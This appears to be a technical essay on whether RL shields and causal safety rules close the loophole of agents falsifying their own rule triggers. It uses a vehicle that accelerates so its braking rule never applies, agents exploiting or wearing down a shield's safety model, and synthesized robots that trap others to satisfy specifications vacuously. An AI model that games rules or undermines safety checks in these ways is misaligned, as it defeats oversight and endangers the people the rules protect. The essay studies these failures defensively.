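# Whether shields and causal safety rules move the self-altered trigger loophole into the world model

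## What is a self-altered trigger, and how are shields and causal rules meant to remove it?

Many safety rules for automatic controllers are conditional. For example, a car must brake once the gap ahead becomes critical, or a tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is running late. Such a rule is *state-triggered*, meaning that it applies only when a stated condition holds in the current state. The condition is a *self-altered trigger* if the controlled agent can use its own earlier actions to keep the condition from holding, so that the rule never applies. This weakness matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, because such a program tends to find a way round a rule whenever doing so increases its reward. Researchers have proposed two relevant remedies. A *shield* blocks or replaces actions that, according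 to a model of the environment, could lead to a violation. A *causal rule* restricts what the agent brings about.

### A vehicle that outruns its own rule

In an invented example, a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle. It brakes at b = 4 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, and it chooses a new action every 0.5 seconds. Its safety rule requires it to brake if braking now avoids a collision and coasting for one more step would make it too late. The first condition keeps the rule from requiring braking that cannot prevent a collision, and the second keeps it from requiring braking long before it is necessary.

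At 12 m from the obstacle and 8 m/s, the vehicle needs 8 m to stop. Coasting for half a second would use 4 m and leave exactly the 8 m it needs, so the rule does not require braking yet. The agent then accelerates at 4 m/s². Half a second later, the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and has covered 4.5 m. It needs 12.5 m to stop but has only 7.5 m left. Braking can no longer prevent a collision, so the first half of the rule's condition is false and stays false until the crash. The agent never breaks the rule because the rule never requires it to brake, though even full braking at this point would leave the vehicle hitting the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s.

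Shortening the half-second step would not close the loophole. At any given speed, the rule applies within a band of distances, which at 8 m/s runs from 8 m up to, but not including, 12 m. The vehicle starts at the outer edge and crosses the band in one step. A shorter step narrows the band, but an accelerating vehicle that starts at the edge still lands beyond it, no matter how short the step is, because the rule's look-ahead is calculated for a coasting vehicle. A designer could fix this case by calculating the look-ahead for the worst available action. The rule would then depend on a prediction for every action the agent might take, so it would already include most of a shield.

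*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of behaviour norm avoidance, in which agents follow the formal rules of a norm while circumventing its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram makes itself late by waiting at a stop, where it picks up extra passengers, and then speeds legally. The tram triggers an exception, while the vehicle makes a condition false, but an exception is just a negated condition.

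Alcaraz tested the idea on six small decision problems. The policy that maximised reward behaved as intended in only one, where an outside obstacle blocks the road and driving on the pavement is the only way through. The most elaborate of three proposed remedies behaved as intended in all six. It keeps separate learned estimates for reward, for violations, and for non-compliance with norms that the agent itself has put out of force, and it ranks reward last. To decide whether the agent is responsible for defeating a norm, it compares the agent's action with the available alternatives, and holds the agent responsible if one of them had a better prospect of keeping the norm in force. The problems are tiny and deterministic, so the result is better evidence that the remedy is coherent than that it would scale.

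### Why making the condition false satisfies the rule

A rule of the form "if A, then G" requires the result G whenever the condition A holds. In ordinary logic this is equivalent to "not A, or G", so an agent can make the rule true either by bringing about G or by making A false. Training that rewards only the truth of the whole rule gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other.

Making A false can be the intended behavior rather than an evasion. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), the property to prove is that if the robot is moving, its distance to the obstacle is greater than zero. A robot that stops makes the condition false, and its designers want it to stop. This implication has the same form as the vehicle's rule, so only the purpose behind the rule distinguishes the robot that stops from the vehicle that speeds up.

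The ambiguity can also get into a proof of safety. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) discusses a car model in which the environment resets the obstacle's position at every cycle, on the assumption that the obstacle is never nearer than the car's minimum braking distance. That distance depends on the car's speed, which the controller sets, so the controller can affect which positions the assumption allows. The assumption still seems reasonable because no controller can stop for something that appears right in front of it. However, a faulty controller can pick an action after which the car has not yet hit the obstacle but can no longer stop in time. The model then discards every continuation in which the obstacle stays where it was and keeps those in which it has moved far enough away, so a controller that would crash can be proved safe.

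Philosophers ran into the same difficulty in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *The Paradox of Derived Obligation/Commitment* (McNamara 2010) sets out a puzzle that goes back to Arthur Prior in 1954. Suppose that "promising commits Bob to meeting you" means "if Bob promises, then it is obligatory that he meets you", with the ordinary "if" of logic. Then any act a person does not perform commits that person to everything. If a person is not standing on his head, for example, then standing on his head commits him to giving away all his money. Moving the obligation to the front, as in "it is obligatory that, if Bob promises, he meets you", does not help, because then any forbidden act commits the person to everything.

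The usual response treats conditional obligation as a separate notion. In the tradition that *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* surveys, possible worlds are ranked from better to worse, and "B is obligatory given A" holds when B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. The comparison excludes worlds where A is false, so making A false no longer fulfills the obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, insist on the same distinction for self-driving cars, using a logic of branching futures and of what an agent "sees to".

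This describes the situation correctly, but it does not forbid the manoeuvre. The conditional obligation "Brake, given that braking still helps" remains true at 7.5 m and 10 m/s, but it requires nothing there, because braking no longer helps. A rule that forbids the acceleration has to apply half a second earlier, at 12 m. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic can supply such a rule, though applying it to this vehicle is an inference from their definitions. In their logic, an agent ought to see to whatever all its optimal actions guarantee, and an action is not optimal if another dominates it. Roughly, one action dominates another if its worst future is at least as good as the other's best, and the reverse does not hold. If futures without a collision have value one and futures with a collision have value zero, then every future after accelerating has value zero, while some futures after coasting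 or braking have value one. Accelerating is therefore dominated, so the agent ought not to accelerate.

The rule that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas analyse shows how easy it is to overlook the earlier moment. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division, begins with "do not hit someone from behind". A car cannot meet this as a flat obligation once a collision is unavoidable, so they prefer a duty to refrain, under which the car must not deliberately ensure a collision. "Deliberately" implies that the car could have done otherwise, so it trivially satisfies the duty in an unavoidable collision. They call the question of how it got there "a separate debugging effort". In the journal version, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, they count it as an advantage of the flat obligation that it lapses automatically when the collision becomes inevitable.

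This is sensible for an engineer writing a controller, because commanding the impossible is useless. But it is a self-altered trigger if the agent can make collisions inevitable and the duty is checked only in the current state. Checking the duty to refrain at 12 m against the whole future does catch the acceleration, because accelerating ensures a crash that coasting could have avoided. The check would miss an action that only made the crash likely. It also requires a model of the vehicle and the road to predict what accelerating leads to.

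### Shields and the region they protect

The standard model for such purposes is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. For the vehicle, a state is a distance and a speed, and each action in a given state has only one possible next state. A *policy* is any way of choosing actions, possibly at random, based on what has happened so far, such as "accelerate whenever the rule does not apply". A *safety specification* defines what must not happen, or how probable it may be. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) expresses it as an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. For the vehicle, the bad states are those in which it meets the obstacle while moving, and the limit is zero.

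The designer computes a shield from a *safety model*, a description of the environment's dynamics. The model determines the *safe region*, the set of states from which, according to the model, a violation can still be avoided. For the vehicle, these are the states in which the stopping distance is at most the remaining distance, or v² ≤ 2bd. This set is also called the winning region or the viability kernel in other literatures.

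A shield sits between the agent and the environment and keeps the system inside the safe region. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two places for it. A pre-shield offers the agent only the acceptable actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose and then replaces an unacceptable choice with a fallback, for example braking. Either way, the shield tests the state that would follow the action. From 12 m and 8 m/s, the test gives these results:

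| Action for 0.5 s | Speed after | Distance after | v² | 2bd | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 6 m/s | 8.5 m | 36 | 68 | admits |
| Coast | 8 m/s | 8 m | 64 | 64 | admits |
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 10 m/s | 7.5 m | 100 | 60 | blocks |

Coasting lands exactly on the boundary, so the shield would block even the gentlest acceleration from this state. Braking for a time t lowers both v² and 2bd by 2bvt − b²t², so if the inequality holds before braking, it keeps holding until the vehicle stops. A vehicle that starts in the safe region therefore always has at least one admissible action, braking, and by induction it never reaches the obstacle. It can also no longer enter the states in which the old rule stopped applying.

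Engineers use this construction in much the same form. The safety controller in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) passes on a requested acceleration only if the distance ahead is at least the minimal safe distance for one whole decision cycle. In one run it follows the requests for 4.15 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s². *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses the corresponding region for an adaptive cruise control that decides every 0.1 seconds. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* allows for an obstacle approaching at up to speed V, which adds Vv/b to the required distance. When v is 8 m/s, an obstacle approaching at 1 m/s raises that distance from 8 m to 10 m, which would have made the coasting step in the table a mistake.

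For systems with less convenient formulas, designers compute the safe region by *reachability analysis*, which finds the states from which a system can reach a given set or stay out of it. The Hamilton–Jacobi version, which comes from optimal control, produces a function whose sign distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones. For the vehicle, this function is d − v²/(2b), the distance left after full braking. It starts at 4 m, and is 0 after coasting and −5 m after accelerating. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that the resulting set is maximal because once the system is outside it, no control signal can prevent failure. A filter can therefore leave the agent alone until it is about to exit the set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) adds that the size of the function serves as a safety margin, and describes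 the set as the largest that a filter can enforce "under the modeled assumptions".

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which brought shields into reinforcement learning, computes the safe region by solving a game. The environment may make any move consistent with an abstract model of it. The safe region, called the winning region, contains the states from which the shield can stay safe against all such moves. Heck and colleagues note that classical shields of this sort never interfere with a policy that is already safe. But they prove that once a small probability of failure is acceptable, no shield can both keep every policy within that limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

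### Rules about what the agent causes

Unlike a shield, which marks out states, a causal rule compares the agent's behaviour with an alternative. It usually does this with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes and from unobserved noise. For the vehicle, one equation gives the next speed from the present speed, the chosen action and the grip of the road, another gives the next distance, and a third determines whether a collision can still be avoided. The noise here is the road's unmeasured grip. To find what would have happened under a different action, one keeps the noise the same, replaces the action, and solves the equations again.

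The replacement comes from a *default policy*, the reference behaviour for the comparison. In this example, the default policy is to coast until the original rule applies, and then brake. A simple causal rule would forbid making a collision unavoidable when the default policy would have left it avoidable. Accelerating at 12 m breaks this rule immediately. The fact that braking is useless later does not excuse the acceleration, because the comparison starts from the moment of choice. More refined versions measure counterfactual harm, which is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the default policy.

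The two remedies treat the accelerating vehicle the same way but can differ in other cases. If a crate falls off a lorry 5 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s is outside the safe region through no act of its own, so it has not broken the causal rule. The shield, however, has no safe action left to allow, and in Pranger and Könighofer's design it falls back on the least unsafe one.

### From a condition on the state to a condition on the model

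Both remedies succeed in the example because the agent can no longer switch off a safety requirement by accelerating. But the new guarantees are also conditional. The inequality v² ≤ 2bd protects the vehicle if its brakes deliver 4 m/s², which worn brakes may not do, and the causal comparison is correct if its equations are. The guarantee "if the environment behaves as the safety model describes, then there is no collision" replaces the rule "if braking now avoids a collision, then brake".

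*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the original construction, makes the new condition explicit. In its game, a state counts as safe if the specification is still intact or if the environment has departed from the abstract model. This is again "not A, or G", where A is now that the environment follows the model and G is that the specification holds. Such a condition is hard to avoid, because no guarantee can hold in an environment that may do anything. But the agent acts on that environment, and it may change the dynamics or learn to collect reward where the model is wrong. Shields and causal rules move the condition from the state into a model, but it is not settled whether the agent can make the condition false there instead.

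## How can an agent make a shield's guarantee lapse?

A shield's guarantee lapses when the real environment is not among those that its safety model allows, and this can happen in three ways. The agent can meet an error in the model by chance, its reward can lead it to one, or its own actions can change the environment until a correct model becomes wrong. Only the last case resembles a self-altered trigger, because the agent itself makes a condition false that used to hold.

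### Two soundness theorems

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* represents both the safety specification and the safety model as automata, simple machines that follow a run step by step and enter an error state when the run breaks a rule. The specification's automaton does so when something unsafe happens. The model's automaton, the "abstraction", does so when the environment makes a move that the model rules out. For a run that starts in the safe region, the soundness theorem then reads:

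*If no run of the real environment takes the abstraction into its error state, then no shielded run takes the specification into its error state, whatever the agent does, and the shield always leaves at least one action.*

The theorem requires a complete list of the moves the environment can make, but not their probabilities. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) has a similar condition for agents that see only part of the state. Such an agent may violate the specification even with a shield if the model's graph of possible transitions differs from the real one.

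Reachability analysis gives a corresponding guarantee for continuous systems. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, write the dynamics as

s′ = μ(s, a) + L(s, a)·w, with ‖w‖² ≤ ε.

Here μ predicts the next state s′ from the state s and the action a, w is a disturbance of limited size, and L scales it. A set X of states is *robustly positive invariant* under a fallback controller if, from any state in X, the controller's action leads back into X for every disturbance within the limit. Suppose that X contains no unsafe state, and that a filter admits an action only if all its possible successors lie in X, and otherwise uses the fallback. The guarantee is then:

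*If the system starts in X, and the real dynamics obey the equation with every disturbance inside the limit, then every filtered run stays in X.*

For the vehicle, w could stand for variation in the road's grip. A designer who expects braking between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s² would compute the safe region using 3.5.

### Where the proofs use the model

The proof of the second guarantee uses induction. Suppose the system is in X at some step. The filter has checked that every successor the equation allows is also in X. The proof assumes that the model is right and the real successor is one of these, so the system is still in X at the next step and the argument repeats. Because the proof relies on this assumption at every step, a single disturbance beyond the limit can put the system outside X, where the induction no longer applies and a safe action may no longer exist.

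The vehicle example shows the same dependence. Braking preserved v² ≤ 2bd because it lowered both sides equally, but it does so only if the real brakes deliver the deceleration b that the model assumes. If they deliver only b′, then over a time t, v² falls by b′(2vt − b′t²) and 2bd falls by b(2vt − b′t²). With brakes at half strength, the left side shrinks half as fast as the right, so a vehicle on the boundary leaves the safe region as soon as it brakes.

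*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* uses the model at a different point. The shield stays in its winning region in any environment, because the game counts any departure from the abstraction as a win. The proof needs the model only in its last step, which infers that the specification is intact from the fact that the shield is in its winning region. That inference is valid only while the abstraction has not reached its error state.

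In its worked example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* merges all the states after an observed departure from the model into one "paradise state", from which the shield always wins. A shield admits every action that leads to a winning state, so from then on it admits every action. The first observed departure therefore ends the guarantee and also switches off the shield, unless the designer adds a fallback. The paper does not dwell on this consequence.

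Worst-case modelling reduces this dependence but does not remove it. Pranger and Könighofer let users replace chance transitions with an adversary's choices, and describe the resulting guarantees as holding regardless of how the environment behaves. But the adversary can choose only among the transitions that the user wrote into the model. If the model includes only brakes that deliver 4 m/s², the adversary cannot choose brakes that deliver 2 m/s². *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics a strong assumption, and adds that most shielding methods make it.

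### Three ways for the condition to fail

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) states the usual premise that a shielded agent acts in "a fixed, *compatible* environment", where compatible means that the shield's model allows it. If the model has errors, the environment is incompatible from the start, whether the agent meets those errors by chance or finds them by pursuing reward. An agent that changes the environment violates the other assumption, that the environment is fixed.

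A chance encounter needs no incentive. Kwon, Lamp and Feng, in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that recommend insulin doses and meals on one simulated diabetes patient per cohort, and then tested them on nine others. The share of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range fell by more than 10%. The policies had never met the new patients, so their reward could not have drawn them towards the differences. (A shield appears in this work as a remedy, which narrowed the gap, and the drop itself occurred in policies without one.)

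*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a robotaxi that had no model of a pedestrian trapped beneath its chassis and drove on, dragging the person along. The paper lists this case under model exploitation, but nothing in its account suggests that a reward had led the vehicle towards that gap in its model, so the case fits better as a model error that the vehicle met by chance.

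For a shield, model exploitation means that the agent gains reward through behaviour that the safety model wrongly rates as safe. The model's error must be permissive. If the model underestimates braking as 3 m/s² when the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the vehicle loses time but stays safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* therefore asks for a conservative abstraction, one that allows at least everything the real environment can do.

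An agent's actions can change the environment so that a model that was correct at first becomes wrong. The water tank example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* comes close to illustrating this. Its specification requires the inflow valve to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear, yet the model permanently fixes the flow through an open valve at 1 to 2 litres per second. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the 100-litre tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest rate add 6 litres. If wear raised the flow to 2.5 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could add 7.5 litres and make the tank overflow.

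Thorough measurement on delivery can expose a model that already misdescribes the equipment, but not one that the agent will later make false, because every measurement of the new equipment agrees with it. Mathematically, the latter model is also incomplete from the start, because it omits the valve's condition. If the state included that condition, wear would be an ordinary transition. A designer who foresees the wear would naturally add the missing variable.

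### The vehicle with worn brakes

The vehicle's shield was computed for brakes that deliver 4 m/s². The agent earns more reward for shorter journeys, so it drives fast and brakes late and hard. Each of these manoeuvres keeps v² ≤ 2bd, so the shield allows them all. Over many journeys, the manoeuvres wear the brakes down until they deliver only 2 m/s².

The vehicle now arrives 8 m from the obstacle at 8 m/s. The shield compares v² = 64 with 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 and certifies the state. The real stopping distance is 64/(2 × 2) = 16 m. Full braking over the remaining 8 m reduces v² from 64 to 32, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at √32, or about 5.7 m/s.

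Much less wear is enough for a collision. A vehicle on the boundary of the shield's safe region hits the obstacle at v√(1 − b′/b), and the square root makes the impact speed rise steeply with the first loss of braking power:

| Real braking | Stopping distance from 8 m/s | Impact speed after braking from 8 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m | none |
| 3.6 m/s² | 8.9 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 10.7 m | 4 m/s |
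| 2 m/s² | 16 m | 5.7 m/s |

The shield's measurements reveal the problem too late. After half a second of braking from 8 m, its model predicts 6 m/s at 4.5 m. The vehicle is actually moving at 7 m/s at 4.25 m, which is outside even the model's safe region, and no available action prevents the crash. Detecting the problem one step earlier would not have helped, because at 12 m and 8 m/s, where the shield allowed coasting, the worn brakes already needed 4 m more than the vehicle had.

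The wear in this story is a side effect that does not directly benefit the agent, but it easily could. Suppose the shield replaces each blocked action with half a second of braking, which slows the vehicle by 2 m/s with new brakes and by 1 m/s with worn ones. An agent whose reward depends on speed then does slightly better with worn brakes, as long as the collisions do not reduce its reward by more than the weaker braking adds.

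### Why a planner cannot aim at the errors and a learner can

Suppose first that the agent is a planner that scores its plans using the shield's own model. In that model, every plan the shield admits is safe. States the shield wrongly certifies look just like those it rightly certifies, so the planner has no reason to prefer them. It can still end up in a wrongly certified state without aiming for it. For example, a planner that seeks short journeys will drive along the edge of the safe region, where a small error is enough to cause a collision, which is a good reason to leave a margin.

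A learner that gets its reward from the real environment can find the error without a model. If the shield admits an unsafe action that earns more reward than the violation loses, the learner will discover this by trial and error and repeat the action. It would learn to avoid a crash that ends the journey, but a vehicle that must stop 2 m short of a line and loses no reward by overshooting would learn to overshoot. Such a mismatch between reward and safety is not unusual. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* gives the example of a car whose reward concerns arriving with enough fuel while its safety constraint concerns collisions, and notes that a learner may accept a small risk to avoid a detour that would greatly reduce its reward.

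The shield also limits which of its model's errors the learner can discover by trial and error to those that make the shield too permissive. The learner can try actions that the model wrongly rates as safe, but the shield blocks actions that the model wrongly rates as dangerous, so the learner never finds out that they are harmless.

A planner will still head for an error in the dynamics, without identifying it as an error, if the error raises the reward it predicts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of a maze where a valid route to the goal takes seven steps, but an imagined one takes three by passing through a wall. If an error like this also hides a danger, a planner that shares the shield's model will walk into the danger. The planner then loses real reward, whereas the learner in the previous paragraphs gains some.

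### Experiments on errors in learned models

Most research on model exploitation concerns the planner's case, in which a policy trains inside a learned model and then fails outside it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the idea to control research of the 1990s and the term to work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. A learned model is unreliable where data are scarce, and a policy that trains only inside the model never encounters the failures that would correct the resulting errors.

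The same paper formally defines two models of the dynamics as exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders by expected reward. It then proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable. If the set of policies includes all small variations on some policy, then any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not prevent exploitability.

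A weaker guarantee is available over short horizons. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities (in total variation distance), and let ε be the largest tolerable reversal, in units of total reward. No reversal exceeds ε in both models as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and an error of 1%, the horizon H is 11 steps. Cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends H only to 101 steps, about nine times as long.

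These results are not about shields and apply to them only in part. They count every reversal in the ranking of policies in either direction, while a shield fails only through permissive errors. The model that sets braking at 3 m/s² instead of 4 would normally be exploitable under this definition, yet a shield computed from it never certifies a doomed state as safe. The theorem therefore does not show that every imperfect shield is unsafe, but it does suggest that accuracy alone is a poor defence and that a safety model should err on the side of caution.

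The size of the errors varies a good deal in practice. For mazes of four sizes, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained ensembles of models on 500 recorded transitions per member. The models predicted 84% to 88% of transitions correctly, and the mistakes were concentrated where the ensemble was uncertain. They then tuned the models on 1,600 judgements about which of two imagined runs looked more realistic, choosing the runs to probe the uncertain regions. Accuracy rose to between 94% and 97%, compared with 90% to 93% when they spread the same number of judgements evenly. The experiment measured the models' accuracy, so it shows how much room there was for exploitation before and after tuning, but it doesn't show an agent exploiting the errors.

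*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a case in which exploitation hardly appeared. Its agent uses a learned model to improve a sequence of actions, carries out the first action, and plans again. On a task that required swinging a two-link pendulum upright, predicted and actual rewards stayed close over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The suggested reasons are a short planning horizon, which agrees with the formula above, and replanning at every step, which lets the agent correct small errors before they grow. This test also had no shield and covered only one task, so it provides limited reassurance.

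Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a shield called a predictive safety filter. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps all predicted outcomes within the constraints and ends in a region where a known controller can hold the system. It chooses the sequence whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed, then carries out that action. Because such a filter plans with a learned model, its own search can select an unsafe plan that a model error makes look feasible, even when the agent has no incentive to exploit the error.

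Their remedy is a further constraint. The filter uses an ensemble of neural networks, whose disagreement indicates a lack of data, and plans must stay where that disagreement is small compared with the ordinary noise. They compared this filter with an earlier one, XMPSC, which also uses an ensemble but lacks the constraint, on a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone, with eight training runs each. Rewards were similar, but the new filter had fewer violations, and its advantage was clearer on the cart and the drone, which have more state variables. They think XMPSC probably did worse because nothing in it prevents model exploitation. The results support that explanation but don't establish it, because the two filters also predict outcomes differently. They also acknowledge that the tested version used simplifications that break the formal guarantee.

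This defence would do little for the vehicle, because networks that all learned from new brakes will keep agreeing with one another after the brakes wear out. Their disagreement can reveal missing data but is little help in detecting outdated data. The theory behind the filter assumes that the region of confident prediction only grows during training, which is reasonable in a fixed environment but false in one that the agent is wearing down.

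### Experiments on agents that change their environment

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what they call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For instance, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The incentive to drive users away can be present without the learner responding to it, because a learner that considers only the immediate reward does not take the later benefit into account. They call such an incentive hidden, and asked what might reveal it.

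In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that optimises only the current round should defect, and simple learning algorithms did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, sacrificing reward now for a better environment later, because the selection step favoured learners that happened to improve their own surroundings. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even without a population, and in those runs it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

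Their countermeasure rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that each one leaves its improvements to another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level in most settings, but it stayed as high as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. The countermeasure did not work well in a simulated news service. Over 20 trials there, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in the more capable recommenders, those with an accuracy above 60%.

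None of these experiments involved a shield, and the simulated news service contained the shift by design. But Krueger and colleagues show that an outer layer of selection, or even a correlation between successive actions, can undo an agent's short-sightedness while the reward function stays the same. This implies that designing an agent to be short-sighted may not remove its reason to alter its environment, so a static shield may not be enough even for such an agent.

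*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models environments whose transition probabilities and rewards both depend on the agent's current policy. Self-driving cars are one example, because pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently once such cars are on the road. Because of this dependence, two notions of a good policy are no longer equivalent. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the environment it brings about, and *performatively optimal* if it earns the most reward once the environment has responded to it.

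One of their examples shows the difference. The policy chooses between two actions, a with probability θ and b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and b gives 1/2 + εθ, where ε is small and positive. Always choosing b is stable and gives 1/2 per step. Choosing a with probability 1/4 gives an average of 1/2 + ε/8, because occasionally choosing the worse action raises the reward for b. An agent that takes its influence into account gives up reward on some steps to shape the environment, as the cooperating learners did.

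In repeated retraining, a learner optimises its policy, deploys it, observes how the environment has changed and optimises again. Mandal and colleagues prove that this process converges to a stable policy for a suitably regularised objective if the environment responds smoothly enough. In their experiments, one agent steers through a grid while others may override its moves, and a parameter β sets how sharply the others react. The process never settled at β = 200, and at β = 10 it settled only with strong enough regularisation, a penalty that keeps the policy from concentrating on a few actions. The result at β = 200 suggests that a designer who plans to measure the environment once and compute a shield from the result may have no settled environment to measure.

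*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to modelling brake wear, which builds up over time. In its framework, the current environment depends on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. Most research on changing environments instead assumes that the changes do not depend on the policy, as *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out. A shield designed for outside changes such as weather may allow for a plausible amount of drift, but its designer has no similar basis for estimating how much drift an agent might cause to increase its reward.

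This research concerns reward and convergence, and none of these studies put a shield around the learner, but its direction is relevant to shields. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier work aimed only for stable policies, and it seeks optimal ones instead. Retraining towards a stable policy adapts the agent to the environment's response. A search for the optimal policy also counts whatever the agent gains by changing the environment. Under a static shield, those gains would include the time a vehicle saves because its worn brakes slow it less at each intervention.

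## Do automatically built controllers win by breaking their own assumptions?

Automatically built controllers often succeed by breaking their own assumptions, unless the method forbids it. In *reactive synthesis*, a program takes a specification and computes a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Most specifications include assumptions about the environment, and the controller sometimes satisfies the specification by making one of them false. The experiments on agents that change their surroundings involved no formal guarantee that could lapse. Reactive synthesis does involve such guarantees, and designers write them down along with the assumptions and every possible move.

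### The game and its specification

Synthesis treats the controller and its environment as two players moving around a graph. A node might record a robot's position and which doors are open. In each round, the environment moves, then the controller observes the move and responds. A *strategy* determines the controller's response to every possible history, and it wins if every run that can occur under it satisfies the specification.

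*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* solves a game of this kind to find its safe region, but only for safety requirements, which concern what must never happen. Many robots also have *liveness* requirements, which concern what must happen eventually or again and again. The usual format for both in robotics is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, write its central part as

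□◇A₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Aₘ ⟹ □◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ,

where □◇S means that the run visits the set of states S infinitely often. In their example, a vacuum robot must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door is open infinitely often. Each Aᵢ is the set of states in which door i is open, and each Gᵢ is the set in which the robot is in room i. Full GR(1) adds conditions on the starting state and on single steps. Engineers accept these restrictions because synthesis from GR(1) takes singly exponential time, while synthesis from full linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time.

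The formula again has the form "not A, or G". A run satisfies it if the robot cleans every room or if one door stays shut forever. If the door cannot open while the robot stands beside it, the robot can win by standing there forever. The specification is then true only because it never applies, which logicians call *vacuous satisfaction*.

### The robot that parks in the way

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show a synthesis tool producing such behaviour in a maze of three columns and two rows. Two robots move at most one cell at a time and cannot enter an occupied cell. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column.

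| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Goal of the controlled robot | Passage | Goal of the other robot |
| Lower row | Start and goal of the other robot | Passage | Start and goal of the controlled robot |

The controlled robot must visit both its goals infinitely often. It could not do so if the other robot stood in the passage forever, so the specification assumes that the other robot also visits both its own goals infinitely often. This assumption is enough to allow a sensible solution. The controlled robot waits in the lower right until the other has gone up through the middle, then enters the lower middle cell. Once the other robot reaches the upper right, the controlled robot continues to the upper left. The two then return in the same way.

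The synthesis tool slugs found a different strategy. If the other robot enters the passage, the controlled robot lets it go up, then drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever, so the other robot can never return to that goal. If the other robot does not set off at once, the controlled robot parks in the lower middle cell and traps the other robot. In both cases the assumption is false, so the specification is satisfied even though the controlled robot never completes its task.

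### Withholding every grant

A system can force its environment to break an assumption without physically obstructing it. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that must answer each request with a grant in the next step. The assumptions are that requests arrive infinitely often and that no request is repeated before a grant. If the system never grants anything, then after the first request the environment can either send another, which breaks the second assumption, or stop sending them, which breaks the first. Either way, the system satisfies the specification without granting any requests.

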